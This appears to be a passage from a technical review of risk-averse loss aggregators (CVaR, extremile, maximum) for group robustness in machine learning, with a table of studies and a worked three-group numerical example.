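| Williamson and Menon | Two groups | CVaR at several levels |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Four or six groups | Mean, equal weights, maximum |
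| *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* | Users | CVaR |
| *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* | Groups of people with different preferences | Maximum |
| *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Bias and Variance Reduction* | Individuals | CVaR, extremile |

The result on MultiNLI is the best evidence that the choice within the family matters. Both remedies put much more weight on rare groups than the ordinary mean does, but only the one whose weights depend on the losses helped the worst group. This supports using a set of weightings instead of a single one. It doesn't show which set to use, since the study included nothing between a single weighting and the set of all weightings.

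No study here isolates the effect of that choice on groups. *SOREL* (2024) trains on three spectral measures, including CVaR and the extremile, using five regression datasets, but it compares only how quickly and accurately different algorithms minimise each measure, and it leaves fairness to future work. Dentcheva and Tian varied the weight on the semideviation but tested no other type of measure. Zhai and colleagues trained on both CVaR and the chi-square score, but over individuals rather than groups, and wrong labels affected both in much the same way.

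A suitable test would need at least three groups, and it would have to adjust the aggregators so that the trained models have the same average loss. Otherwise, one aggregator may look better for the worst group simply because it puts more weight there. Suppose two models have these losses on three equal groups:

| | Group losses | Mean | CVaR, β = ⅔ | Higher loss of two random people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
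| First model | 0.10, 0.16, 0.40 | 0.220 | 0.280 | 0.287 |
| Second model | 0.10, 0.28, 0.28 | 0.220 | 0.280 | 0.260 |

The two models have the same mean and the same CVaR, but the second does clearly better on the last score. The worst group's loss is 0.40 under one model and 0.28 under the other, so the choice of aggregator could matter a good deal to the people in that group. These experiments don't show whether real training problems offer such choices. If the models that a developer can actually reach lie close to a single line from low average loss to low maximum loss, every aggregator in the family will select a point on that line, and only the amount of weight on the worst groups will matter.
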